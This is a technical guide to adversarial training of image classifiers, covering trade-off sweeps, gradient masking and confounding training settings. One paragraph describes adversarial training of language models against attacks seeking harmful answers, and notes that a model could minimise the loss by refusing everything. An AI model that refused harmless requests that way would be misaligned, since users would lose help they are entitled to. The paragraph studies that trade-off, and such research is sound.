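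Extra training images can change the curve more than β does. Dong and colleagues reached 86.83% clean and 52.02% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. With a million additional images from a generative model, a network of similar size reached 87.74% and 59.48%. Both accuracies rose, whereas every increase of β in the ResNet-18 sweep lowered clean accuracy. The second network also trained for the equivalent of 800 epochs instead of 100, so the images may not account for the whole gain. A developer who adds generated data should run at least a short new sweep, because the earlier trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy no longer apply.

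### Running a new sweep

A sensible first set of β values for TRADES is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, because doubling β spaces the networks fairly evenly along the curve. In the original CIFAR-10 sweep, each doubling lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points. If robust accuracy is still rising at 16, the sweep should go higher. One or two more values can then go in the gap where the final choice is likely to fall.

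A weight that runs from 0 to 1 needs different spacing. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the attacked loss by β and the clean loss by 1 − β. The trade-off depends on the ratio β/(1 − β), and repeatedly doubling that ratio from 1 gives β = 0.5, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.89.

**Seeds.** Robust accuracy in the original sweep varied between runs by up to about 0.3 points for β of 1 or more, and by 1.2 points at β = 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.3 and each weight has three seeds, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/3), or about 0.24, so differences of less than half a point are uncertain. Five seeds lower that threshold only to about 0.4, so it makes sense to run three seeds at every weight and add more only for the closest candidates.

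β should be chosen on a validation set, because choosing it on the test images inflates the final test score. If ten weights were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest score would be 0.46 points too high on average. Holding back 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for validation avoids this bias. If exactly one of two networks is correct on 10% of those images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of √(0.1/5,000), or 0.45 points. With 500 images, the number in the smoothing sweep, it would be 1.4 points.

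Robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, which is called robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues observed a strong case in a 200-epoch PGD-AT run. If the peak comes at different times for different values of the trade-off weight β, comparing only the final networks mixes the effect of β with that of training length. A fair rule is to test every epoch's network on the validation images with a short PGD attack and keep the best one for each value of β.

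PGD is good enough for choosing checkpoints, but the chosen checkpoints should be evaluated with AutoAttack. Every setting except the trade-off weight stays fixed, including the training radius, because changing the radius also shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

Testing five weights with three seeds each requires 15 training runs. Dong and colleagues report about 3.3 minutes per epoch for TRADES with ResNet-18, so 15 runs of 100 epochs would take about 82 hours on similar hardware, not counting AutoAttack tests.

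### Choosing a point on the curve

The accuracy curve does not single out a best weight. A developer needs a rule that reflects how people will use the network, and common rules can disagree completely. Applied to the original ResNet-18 sweep, five of them choose five different weights:

| Rule | β | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust network with at least 87% clean accuracy | 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
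| Lowest expected cost, in the example below | 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| Highest sum of clean and robust accuracy | 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| Highest harmonic mean of the two | 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| Highest robust accuracy | 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The cost rule needs two estimates: the share q of inputs that an attacker will control, and the cost k of an error on an attacked input, relative to an error on an ordinary one. The expected cost per input is

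(1 − q) · (1 − clean accuracy) + q · k · (1 − robust accuracy)

Raising β is worthwhile as long as the exchange rate is above (1 − q)/(qk). In the example, an attacker controls 10% of inputs and each error on them is six times as harmful as an error on other inputs, so the threshold is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The rate is 2.0 from β = 1 to 2 and 1.0 from β = 2 to 3, so only the first increase is worthwhile.

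Maximising the sum of clean and robust accuracy applies the same rule with a threshold of 1, which assumes that half of all inputs are attacked and that all errors are equally serious. Maximising robust accuracy alone assumes that every input is attacked. Few applications fit either assumption, so these scores are poor defaults. The harmonic mean favours networks whose two accuracies are closer together, which is not a benefit in itself.

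A minimum clean accuracy is easier to set when users will not accept a network below a certain standard. Nandi and colleagues recommend fixing clean accuracy when comparing methods, and show how a comparison at equal noise can mislead. They compared smoothing with Gaussian noise and smoothing with uniform noise, using the average certified L1 radius. At a noise level of 0.25, Gaussian noise gave a larger radius (0.430 against 0.331) but lower clean accuracy (76.4% against 86.4%). When they raised the uniform noise to 1.00, its clean accuracy fell to 75.2%, close to the Gaussian figure, and its radius grew to 0.967, more than twice the Gaussian radius.

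Small differences can decide which β any of these rules selects. The sum at β = 3 is 0.05 points higher than at β = 2. The network at β = 1 passes the 87% minimum by 0.01 points with a spread of ±0.28, so about half of retrained networks would fail it. A developer who must meet that minimum would do better with β = 0.6, which had 87.50% ± 0.16 clean accuracy and 43.37% robust accuracy. Training the extra seeds is worthwhile when the candidates are this close.

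It is best to decide on the rule for choosing the weight before running the sweep. Otherwise a developer can pick whichever rule favours the network they prefer, and on this curve every whole-number weight from 1 to 5 has a rule that would justify it.

### One network for many weights

A sweep produces a separate network for each weight, so changing the balance later means switching networks or training another. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a single network that takes the weight as an input. Its loss puts weight λ on the attacked images and 1 − λ on the clean ones. Training repeatedly samples λ from a fixed set and uses each value both in the loss and as the input. Small added layers scale and shift the network's internal features according to λ. The network also normalises the features of clean and attacked images separately, because their statistics differ.

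After training, the user can set λ to favour accuracy in ordinary conditions and robustness when an attack seems likely. The paper reports accuracies similar to, and sometimes better than, those of networks trained separately for each weight. The method needs one training run and one stored network instead of several. Testing still requires a separate attack for each setting of λ, because each setting behaves as a different classifier.

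### The same sweep for language models

Adversarial training of language models has a similar trade-off between resisting prompts that seek harmful answers and still helping with harmless requests. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) train a model to refuse harmful requests even when an attack alters its internal representation of the prompt. To the training loss, they add λ times the KL divergence between the trained and original models' answers on ordinary conversations. A larger λ therefore protects ordinary behaviour, the opposite of what a larger β does in TRADES. At λ = 0, a model could minimise the loss by refusing everything, much as a constant classifier minimises the TRADES loss when β is very large. A sweep over λ would plot the share of attacks that fail on one axis and the share of harmless requests still answered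 on the other. The number of attack steps must stay fixed during the sweep, because Hu and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change and control the attack's strength only through its steps. They tuned their settings on an earlier training method and reused them for their own, so a separate sweep might find a better λ for the new method.

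## Checking that measured robustness is real

An attack that misses adversarial examples makes a network look more robust than it is. If it misses about as many at every trade-off weight, the accuracy curve moves up but keeps its shape, and a sweep over β still points to a sensible choice. The danger is an attack that misses more at some weights than at others. Invented numbers show what can happen:

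| β | Clean | True robust accuracy | Measured with a weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 40% | 52% |
| 3 | 85% | 44% | 49% |
| 6 | 82% | 46% | 50% |

β = 1 is the least robust of the three, but a developer who saw only the measured figures would choose it because it appears to be best on both counts.

### How gradient attacks fail

The usual cause of such errors is gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as a state in which the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. An attack that follows the gradient therefore doesn't reach these examples, even though they exist.

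Sometimes the gradient that PGD follows vanishes. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. If the correct class's score exceeds all the others by more than about 104, single-precision arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to 0 and the correct one to 1. Every entry of the gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD stays at its starting point. Multiplying all of a vulnerable network's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its predicted classes.

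*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a case of overstated robustness in networks that read marks on ballots. The researchers raised the L-infinity budget to 255/255, which lets an attacker replace an image with any other image, so robust accuracy should have been 0%. One network still had 16% accuracy under a version of PGD with momentum, because rounding produced zero gradients.

Milder rounding errors also weaken attacks. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a CIFAR-100 network had 33.09% accuracy under 100 steps of a cross-entropy attack. A loss designed to reduce rounding errors lowered the accuracy to 29.28% in the same number of steps, close to the 28.86% measured with AutoAttack.

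In other networks the gradient is large but misleading. An evaluation of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence plots its loss around an image and shows a spiky surface with many local minima, where gradient steps get stuck. The defence's random processing of its input causes part of the problem, so the evaluation also plots the loss averaged over repeated runs.

### How large a gap is normal

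PGD gives a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack even on networks without gradient masking, so a gap between the two does not prove masking on its own. *ExGrad* (2026) reports each stage of the attack separately for PGD-AT networks. PGD used 20 steps on the CIFAR datasets and 10 on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | PGD | APGD-CE | APGD-T | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
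| CIFAR-10 | 53.41% | 52.69% | 49.15% | 49.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.82% | 28.23% | 24.43% | 24.42% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.31% | 48.31% | 44.82% | 44.81% |

The total gap is 4.3 to 4.5 points. Most of it appears between APGD-CE and APGD-T, which use the same search method but different losses and targets. The last two attacks in AutoAttack, one of which uses no gradients, lower accuracy by at most another 0.03 points. This pattern is expected of a network without serious gradient masking. The PGD figures are probably slightly too high because the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on the test images.

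The normal gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under stronger attacks depends on the dataset and the training. On SVHN, Gowal and colleagues trained a network with PGD-AT and measured 57.82% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 50.08% under their strongest set of attacks, a gap of 7.7 points. The gap was 3.3 points for a network of the same size trained with TRADES and several other improvements. A gap is therefore suspicious if it is much larger than the gap for a trusted network on the same data, or if it changes sharply along a sweep.

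### False robustness in TRADES

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that attack failure can vary with β. They repeatedly trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and compared accuracy under ten-step PGD with accuracy under AutoAttack. Some runs had a PGD accuracy that was far too high given their AutoAttack accuracy, but other runs with the same settings did not.

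This was more likely at lower values of β, with smaller batches, with larger learning rates and on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. At β = 1 on CIFAR-100, all ten runs were affected. If the true rate at that setting were below 74%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing this in all ten runs. A CIFAR-100 sweep that starts at β = 1 and relies on PGD is therefore likely to begin with a false result.

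When only some runs fail, an experiment with a few seeds can easily miss the problem. If one run in five is affected, all three runs in a three-seed experiment will be sound about half the time. If one of the three is affected and its score is 12 points too high, the average rises by 4 points, which is a larger change than many steps along the trade-off curve produce.

Li and colleagues identify the cause as gradient masking. Training can lower the TRADES penalty by keeping the prediction stable throughout the ball, or by making the loss surface so irregular that the training attack fails to find adversarial examples. Either can produce the same loss. The effect of β is harder to explain. A plausible reason is that the clean term dominates the loss when β is small, so the network keeps using features that an attacker can change, and gradient masking becomes the easier way to reduce the penalty.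 Small batches and large learning rates make the updates noisier, which may make gradient masking more likely.

**Warning signs.** One measurement that Li and colleagues used during training is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which shows whether the attack has converged. For an L-infinity attack that ends with a change δ, at a point where the gradient of the loss is g, it is

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − Σ gᵢδᵢ

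The first term is the largest possible rise in loss within the budget for this gradient, and the second is the rise that δ achieves, both to first order. Suppose the gradient is (0.2, −0.3, 0.6) and ε is 0.06. An attack that ends at (0.06, −0.06, 0.06) has a FOSC of 0.066 − 0.066 = 0. An attack that ends at (0.06, 0.06, 0.06) has a FOSC of 0.066 − 0.030 = 0.036, because its second entry has the wrong sign. High values mean that the attack stopped when it could still have raised the loss, which is typical of an irregular loss surface.

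They also tracked step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS), which measures whether the gradient keeps its direction from one attack step to the next, as it mostly does on a smooth surface. Neither FOSC nor SGCS catches every kind of masking. For example, if rounding has made the gradient exactly zero, FOSC is also zero, and the attack appears to have converged perfectly.

Some affected runs returned to normal later in training without intervention. This suggested the remedy of adding Gaussian noise to the input images whenever FOSC rises above a threshold. Li and colleagues also suggest retraining, or changing the settings that make the problem more likely.

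Raising β isn't a solution within a sweep, because the sweep is meant to vary β. Adding noise is better, but if noise is added only at low values of β, the networks no longer differ in β alone. The fairest approach is to use the same FOSC rule at every value of β and report how often it added noise.

Choosing a checkpoint is also harder because a run can recover from masking. Keeping the epoch with the best accuracy under a short PGD attack works well for stable runs, but in an unstable run it tends to select an epoch when masking was at its worst. Testing the top few checkpoints with APGD-T on some validation images guards against this.

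*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, repeats Li and colleagues' explanation and remedies, but it is not a replication. Gowal and colleagues' results are at least consistent with the view that the settings matter more than the method. On CIFAR-10, their standard TRADES networks lost less than 2 points of robust accuracy when tested with stronger attacks instead of PGD, and their PGD-AT networks lost about 3.

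### MART and training with a margin loss

The same error can also reverse the ranking of two networks. Gowal and colleagues trained a very large network with MART and extra unlabelled images, and measured 71.08% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Stronger attacks reduced it to 60.63%. Their best TRADES network of the same size, also trained with extra images, had 67.16% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 65.87% under the stronger attacks. The MART network was therefore about 4 points ahead under PGD but about 5 points behind under the stronger attacks. The two networks differ in more than the loss, so this comparison is weak evidence about which loss is better.

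They call this case extreme. On a smaller network trained without extra images, MART reached 51.93% accuracy under the stronger attacks and TRADES reached 51.91%.

The loss that the training attack maximises also matters. Gowal and colleagues compared cross-entropy, KL divergence and the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 without extra images. The weaker test is 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss.

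| Method | Loss used by the training attack | PGD, 40 steps | Stronger attacks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| PGD-AT | KL divergence | 50.67% | 48.53% | 2.14 |
| PGD-AT | Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 53.85% | 51.91% | 1.94 |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 |

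PGD-AT with the margin loss has the best score under PGD but the second worst under the stronger attacks. With extra images, it goes from first to last, and its score drops by 6.35 points. Both the training and the PGD test used the margin loss, so the networks seem to have learned to resist that particular attack, and a test that closely resembles the training attack is a poor measure of robustness.

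Gowal and colleagues warn that training attacks with fewer than seven steps often produce masked gradients unless the developer takes special care. Under their strong attacks, PGD-AT networks trained with one, two and ten steps had robust accuracies of 33.48%, 47.75% and 50.80%, respectively.

### Why attack strength depends on the norm

An attack that works well under L-infinity may fail under L2 on the same network. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, built an L2 attack that uses the piecewise linearity of many networks instead of climbing the loss. These networks divide the space of images into regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the pixels. Finding the misclassified point in a region that is nearest to the original image is therefore a quadratic programme,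 which a computer can solve efficiently. The attack starts from an image that the network puts in another class and solves this problem in that image's region. It then samples a random point near the solution and repeats the search in the new region, keeping the smallest change it finds.

They compared it with established attacks on 500 MNIST images. The results for an L2 budget of 2.0 are:

| Training | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini–Wagner | Region attack |
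|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| PGD-AT, L2 | 69.8% | 67.2% | 70.6% | 68.0% |
| PGD-AT, L-infinity | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |

All four attacks give robust accuracies within about 3 points of each other on the L2-trained network, but the best of the older attacks overestimates robust accuracy by 50 points on the L-infinity-trained network. PGD with one start makes L-infinity training look like the best of the three for L2 robustness, although it gives almost none at this budget.

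Thresholding can explain this. Suppose a network's first layer sets pixel values below 0.3 to 0 and values above 0.7 to 1. On black-and-white digits, no L-infinity change smaller than 0.3 has any effect, so the robustness under that norm is real. But an L2 budget of 2.0 can move 41 of the 784 pixels by 0.31, past the threshold. An attacker could use this to change the answer, but the gradient at the original image is zero, so it doesn't show which pixels to change. Mądry and colleagues found filters of this kind in their L-infinity-trained MNIST network.

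The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, PGD with many restarts, Carlini–Wagner and the region attack agreed to within about 1 point on both adversarially trained networks. At a budget of 1.25, PGD with 10,000 restarts left the L2-trained network with 30.2% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one with 32.4%, while Carlini–Wagner left them with 11.4% and 12.0%. PGD can therefore miss many L2 adversarial examples whether the network was trained with L2 or L-infinity. Carlini–Wagner can also be the weaker attack. On an MNIST network trained for provable L-infinity robustness, it left 66.2% accuracy at a budget of 2.0, while PGD left 17.6%. The region attack was reliable throughout but took 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images.

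Newer work finds a smaller version of the same problem in AutoAttack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's answer. The combination was chosen on 17 networks and tested on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each. Under L2 at the standard budgets, measured robust accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower with the combination than with AutoAttack. Under L-infinity it was 0.2 points higher, so AutoAttack was slightly stronger there.

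The L2 difference varies widely between networks, averaging 0.7 points on the eight CIFAR-10 networks and 2.9 on the five ImageNet ones. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack measured 20.3% robust accuracy and the new combination 15.5%, so about a quarter of the robustness AutoAttack measured was false. The version of the combination that uses the least computation was at least as strong as AutoAttack under L2 on all 13 test networks, so extra computation isn't the main reason for the difference.

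Of those 13 networks, 12 were trained against L-infinity attacks and none against L2 attacks. The other 17 include four L2-trained networks, on which the two methods agree to within 0.1 points. AutoAttack's L2 scores therefore look accurate for L2-trained networks and somewhat too high for L-infinity-trained ones, which biases a comparison between the two. All the attacks in the new combination use gradients, so it can't replace a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking.

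### Checks to run on a sweep

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) looks for three signs of gradient masking: robust accuracy that does not fall as the perturbation budget grows, a one-step attack that succeeds more often than an iterative one, and robustness that depends on random gradients. The list below adds checks for the failures described above.

1. **Run a gradient-free attack beside PGD.** AutoAttack's Square Attack is the usual choice. If it fools the network on images that the gradient attacks could not, the gradients are misleading. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a pass: on networks from a fast training method, the full AutoAttack found nothing beyond its two APGD attacks. A pass is reassuring but not conclusive, because random search is often weaker than a gradient attack that works.

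2. **Add steps and restarts.** Accuracy should soon level off. If it keeps falling, the attack has not converged, and the score reflects how long it ran. The large drop that 10,000 restarts caused on the L-infinity-trained MNIST network was a clear warning that its true L2 accuracy was lower still. Extra steps do not help when the gradient is exactly zero.

3. **Change the attack's loss.** Compare PGD on cross-entropy with APGD-T. A drop well above the one for a PGD-AT network on the same dataset suggests masking, or a network that has adapted to its training attack.

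4. **Compare one step with many.** FGSM should not beat PGD at the same budget. If it does, PGD is getting stuck on an irregular surface or has a badly chosen step size.

5. **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** An L-infinity budget of 1, or an L2 budget of 55.4 on CIFAR-10, allows any image at all. Accuracy above zero at that point means that the attack is broken or the gradients have vanished. A curve that flattens out earlier is also suspect, like PGD's L2 results on CIFAR-10.

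6. **Repeat the checks at every β and for every seed.** A large gap only at low weights suggests the instability that Li and colleagues found, and those networks need retraining before anyone draws the curve. A sample of 1,000 test images is enough for a first look: if the stronger attack fools the network on an extra 4% of them, the standard error of that gap is about 0.6 points.

7. **Repeat them in both norms.** If a network passes under L-infinity and fails under L2, its L-infinity score may still be sound, but its L2 score is not. For L-infinity-trained networks, add a minimum-norm L2 attack to AutoAttack and count an image as robust only if it survives both.

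## Separating the weight's effect from the training radius and other settings

Even when the attack is reliable, something other than the training losses can cause a difference in robust accuracy between them. The trade-off weight is one of several settings that exchange clean accuracy for robust accuracy. If a new loss raises robust accuracy by two points and lowers clean accuracy by two points, the old loss might have given the same result with one setting changed. Some other settings raise robust accuracy while barely lowering clean accuracy. If researchers choose these settings well for their own method and badly for the baseline, they will credit the method with a gain that came from the settings.

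### The training radius as a second control

PGD-AT has no trade-off weight, but its training radius can differ from the test budget. A larger radius makes the training attack stronger, which usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy.

For small radii, the effects of the radius and β can be compared directly. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula, PGD-AT under L-infinity amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty of ε‖g‖₁, so a 20% larger radius gives a 20% larger penalty. TRADES instead penalizes the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. This divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so for small changes to the image, the divergence grows with the square of their size. The TRADES penalty is therefore roughly proportional to βε², and a 20% larger radius has about the same effect as multiplying β by 1.44, such as raising it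 from 6 to 8.6.

Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, varied the training radius together with the share of each batch that they replaced with attacked images. They trained 50 combinations on each of two datasets, ten times each, and found that the best region differed between the datasets. In a separate search on SVHN, they looked for the most robust network, first with no limit on clean accuracy and then allowing a loss of at most 14 points from ordinary training. They tested with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.03:

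| Limit on lost clean accuracy | Share attacked | Training radius | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| 14 points | 22% | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

The first network has 1.7 points more robust accuracy but 14.7 points less clean accuracy, and few developers would want that trade. Robust accuracy on SVHN had several peaks. It fell sharply when the radius and the attacked share were both high, probably because the network was too small. A sweep that varies only one of these two settings can therefore miss the better networks.

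### PGD-AT and TRADES in one training pipeline

Gowal and colleagues trained PGD-AT at three radii and TRADES at one, using the same architecture (WideResNet-28-10) and training settings. They tested every network at L-infinity 8/255 with their strong set of attacks, and repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra unlabelled images.

| Method and training radius | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
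|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| PGD-AT, 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| PGD-AT, 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

The first row averages ten runs. Without extra images, those runs had a spread of 0.23 points in robust accuracy and 1.20 points in clean accuracy. Each of the other rows comes from the better of two runs, chosen on validation images. This selection could inflate the row's robust accuracy by about 0.1 points.

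At the same radius and without extra images, TRADES has 1.11 points higher robust accuracy than PGD-AT. If 0.23 is the standard deviation for both methods, the standard error of this difference is about 0.24, so the gain is real. But TRADES has 2.11 points lower clean accuracy. Compared with PGD-AT trained at 9.6/255, TRADES has only 0.10 points higher robust accuracy, with a standard error of about 0.33, and 0.86 points lower clean accuracy, which is also within the noise. Training PGD-AT at a 20% larger radius therefore removes any measurable advantage of TRADES without extra images.

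With extra images, TRADES has 0.68 points higher robust accuracy than PGD-AT trained at 9.6/255, a gap of about twice the standard error, but 1.03 points lower clean accuracy. Raising the PGD-AT radius from 8.8/255 to 9.6/255 added only 0.05 points of robust accuracy, so PGD-AT may level off before it reaches the TRADES score. TRADES is probably somewhat better here for a developer who wants the highest robust accuracy. The results don't show that it is better at 89% or 90% clean accuracy.

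Gowal and colleagues report that TRADES did not benefit in the same way from a larger radius, possibly because its penalty already controls the trade-off. This is consistent with the βε² approximation, under which the larger radius is equivalent to a 44% increase in β. Such an increase adds little robustness if β is already on the flat part of the accuracy curve.

The loss that the training attack maximises also affects the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues switched the PGD-AT attack from cross-entropy to KL divergence, clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.21% and robust accuracy fell by 2.27 points. Switching the TRADES attack from KL divergence to cross-entropy gave 83.01% clean and 52.76% robust accuracy. Compared with PGD-AT at 9.6/255, this variant had similar clean accuracy and 0.95 points more robust accuracy, a difference of almost three standard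 errors. This is better evidence for the TRADES loss than the standard version provides, although it is the best of three variants. With extra images, the same variant reached 89.12% clean and 58.98% robust accuracy, almost the same as PGD-AT at 9.6/255.

Changes unrelated to the loss gave gains of similar size in this pipeline. Averaging the network's parameters over recent training steps added 1.41 points of robust accuracy without extra images and 0.73 with them. Using Swish, a smoother activation function, added 0.8 and 1.13 points respectively. Drawing more of each batch from the extra images added 0.95 points. If two papers differ in any of these settings, a one-point difference in robust accuracy is weak evidence about which loss is better.

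### Weight decay, batch normalisation and early stopping

Weight decay shrinks every network parameter slightly at each update. Papers on adversarial training often copy this setting from earlier code. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings behind 21 methods for CIFAR-10. The methods used weight decay of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, trained for 30 to 300 epochs, and used batches of 32 to 256 images.

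They then trained WideResNet-34-10 networks with different values of weight decay. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at L-infinity 8/255:

| Weight decay | PGD-AT: clean / AutoAttack | TRADES: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 86.14% / 48.72% | 84.50% / 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% / 52.19% | 84.04% / 53.83% |

The larger weight decay raises robust accuracy by 3.47 points for PGD-AT and 2.89 for TRADES, and changes clean accuracy by less than half a point. It therefore improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, whereas changing β or the training radius mostly raises one at the expense of the other. With a weight decay of 0.0001, PGD-AT had 46.43% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost six points less than with 0.0005.

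These results resolve a contradiction between three studies. Zhang and colleagues found TRADES more robust than PGD-AT, Rice, Wong and Kolter found the opposite in 2020, and Gowal and colleagues again found TRADES more robust. Pang and colleagues traced the disagreement to weight decay. Zhang and colleagues used 0.0002 for both methods and Gowal and colleagues used 0.0005 for both, but Rice, Wong and Kolter used 0.0005 for PGD-AT and 0.0002 for TRADES. The table reproduces all three outcomes, with TRADES ahead by 2.22 points when both methods use 0.0002, ahead by 1.64 when both use 0.0005, and behind by 1.25 when only PGD-AT uses the larger value. In the two equal comparisons, TRADES also has lower clean accuracy, by 1.64 and 2.03 points, so they don't establish that its trade-off curve is better.

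The batch normalisation mode used while generating training attacks has a smaller effect. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal features using their mean and variance, taken either from the current batch ("train mode") or from running averages ("eval mode"), and implementations differ in which they use. Across six architectures, Pang and colleagues found that eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

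The length of training affects the results because of robust overfitting. In the example given by locuslab's *robust overfitting* (2020), the code release for the study by Rice, Wong and Kolter, this overfitting begins after the first cut in the learning rate. The original TRADES code avoids most of it because it cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, but a PGD-AT baseline that runs for 200 epochs and keeps the final network is still subject to it.

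Some methods also stop the training attack early, once it has fooled the network on an image. In one of Pang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy by 4.04 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.36 points under ten-step PGD, but by 2.47 points under AutoAttack. Early stopping was therefore largely another way to trade robustness for clean accuracy.

Batch size and learning rate have to change together. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 images on WideResNet-34-10 lowered PGD accuracy from 56.60% to 50.17%, but also quadrupling the learning rate brought it back to 55.49%. Pang and colleagues estimate that switching between the usual TRADES settings and those of Rice, Wong and Kolter can change robust accuracy by about 5 points in total. That is more than twenty times the spread across Gowal and colleagues' ten runs.

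The best settings can also depend on the attacker. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied attackers who cannot see inside the network. Some build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target, and others query the target repeatedly. A lower learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, and a higher one improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. They argue that a higher learning rate produces a smoother network, which is harder to attack with queries but more similar to the smooth substitutes that transfer attackers use. They did not test attacks with full access to the network, so their results don't show which learning rate is best for AutoAttack scores. The results do suggest that tuning against one kind of attack can weaken a network against another.

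### Training radius against test budget

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained PGD-AT networks at five L-infinity radii and tested each network at all five. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18. The attack is 20-step PGD except in the last column.

| Training radius | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, AutoAttack |
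|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% | 7.12% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% | 31.29% |

For a test budget of 8/255, varying the training radius gives an accuracy curve much like the one from varying β. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rises by 5.5 points for each point of clean accuracy lost as the radius increases from 1/255 to 2/255, by 3.4 points from 2/255 to 4/255, and by 1.0 point from 4/255 to 8/255.

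Hou and Liu stress that the best network for each budget is nearly always the one trained at that budget. The exception here is 4/255, where training at 4/255 or 8/255 gives almost the same robust accuracy. A developer who expects attacks of 4/255 would still choose to train at 4/255, because it gives 4.4 points more clean accuracy. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, the network trained at 4/255 also has higher robust accuracy at that budget than the one trained at 8/255 (63.09% versus 60.88% under AutoAttack).

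The absolute scores in the table are low. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with PGD-AT at 8/255, had 82.52% clean accuracy and 48.51% under AutoAttack, 17 points more than the comparable network in the table. The 11.8-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack is also far above the usual four or five. Hou and Liu used a weight decay of 0.00002, while Pang and colleagues recommend 0.0005, and trained for 200 epochs without stating whether they stopped early. Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, but used a weight decay of 0.0005 and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation images. Comparing the table's rows is still useful because they share one recipe, but a better recipe might change how much clean accuracy is lost for each point of robust accuracy gained.

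### A network that takes the budget as an input

Training a separate network for every budget soon requires a lot of compute. Hou and Liu instead train a single network, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), which receives the expected budget ε along with the image. It turns ε into a list of sines and cosines at random frequencies, and a small added network converts these into a scale and a shift for each channel of the internal features. During training, the procedure samples a budget for the attack, choosing zero more often than the others, and gives the network the same value. The additions increase ResNet-18's parameter count by 4.6%.

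The next table compares TCN, told the correct budget each time, with the best of the five PGD-AT networks at that budget:

| Test budget | Best PGD-AT, PGD attack | TCN, PGD attack | Best PGD-AT, AutoAttack | TCN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 86.80% | 87.46% | 83.65% | 84.25% |
| 2/255 | 79.28% | 80.49% | 75.03% | 73.92% |
| 4/255 | 65.71% | 66.36% | 56.97% | 54.66% |
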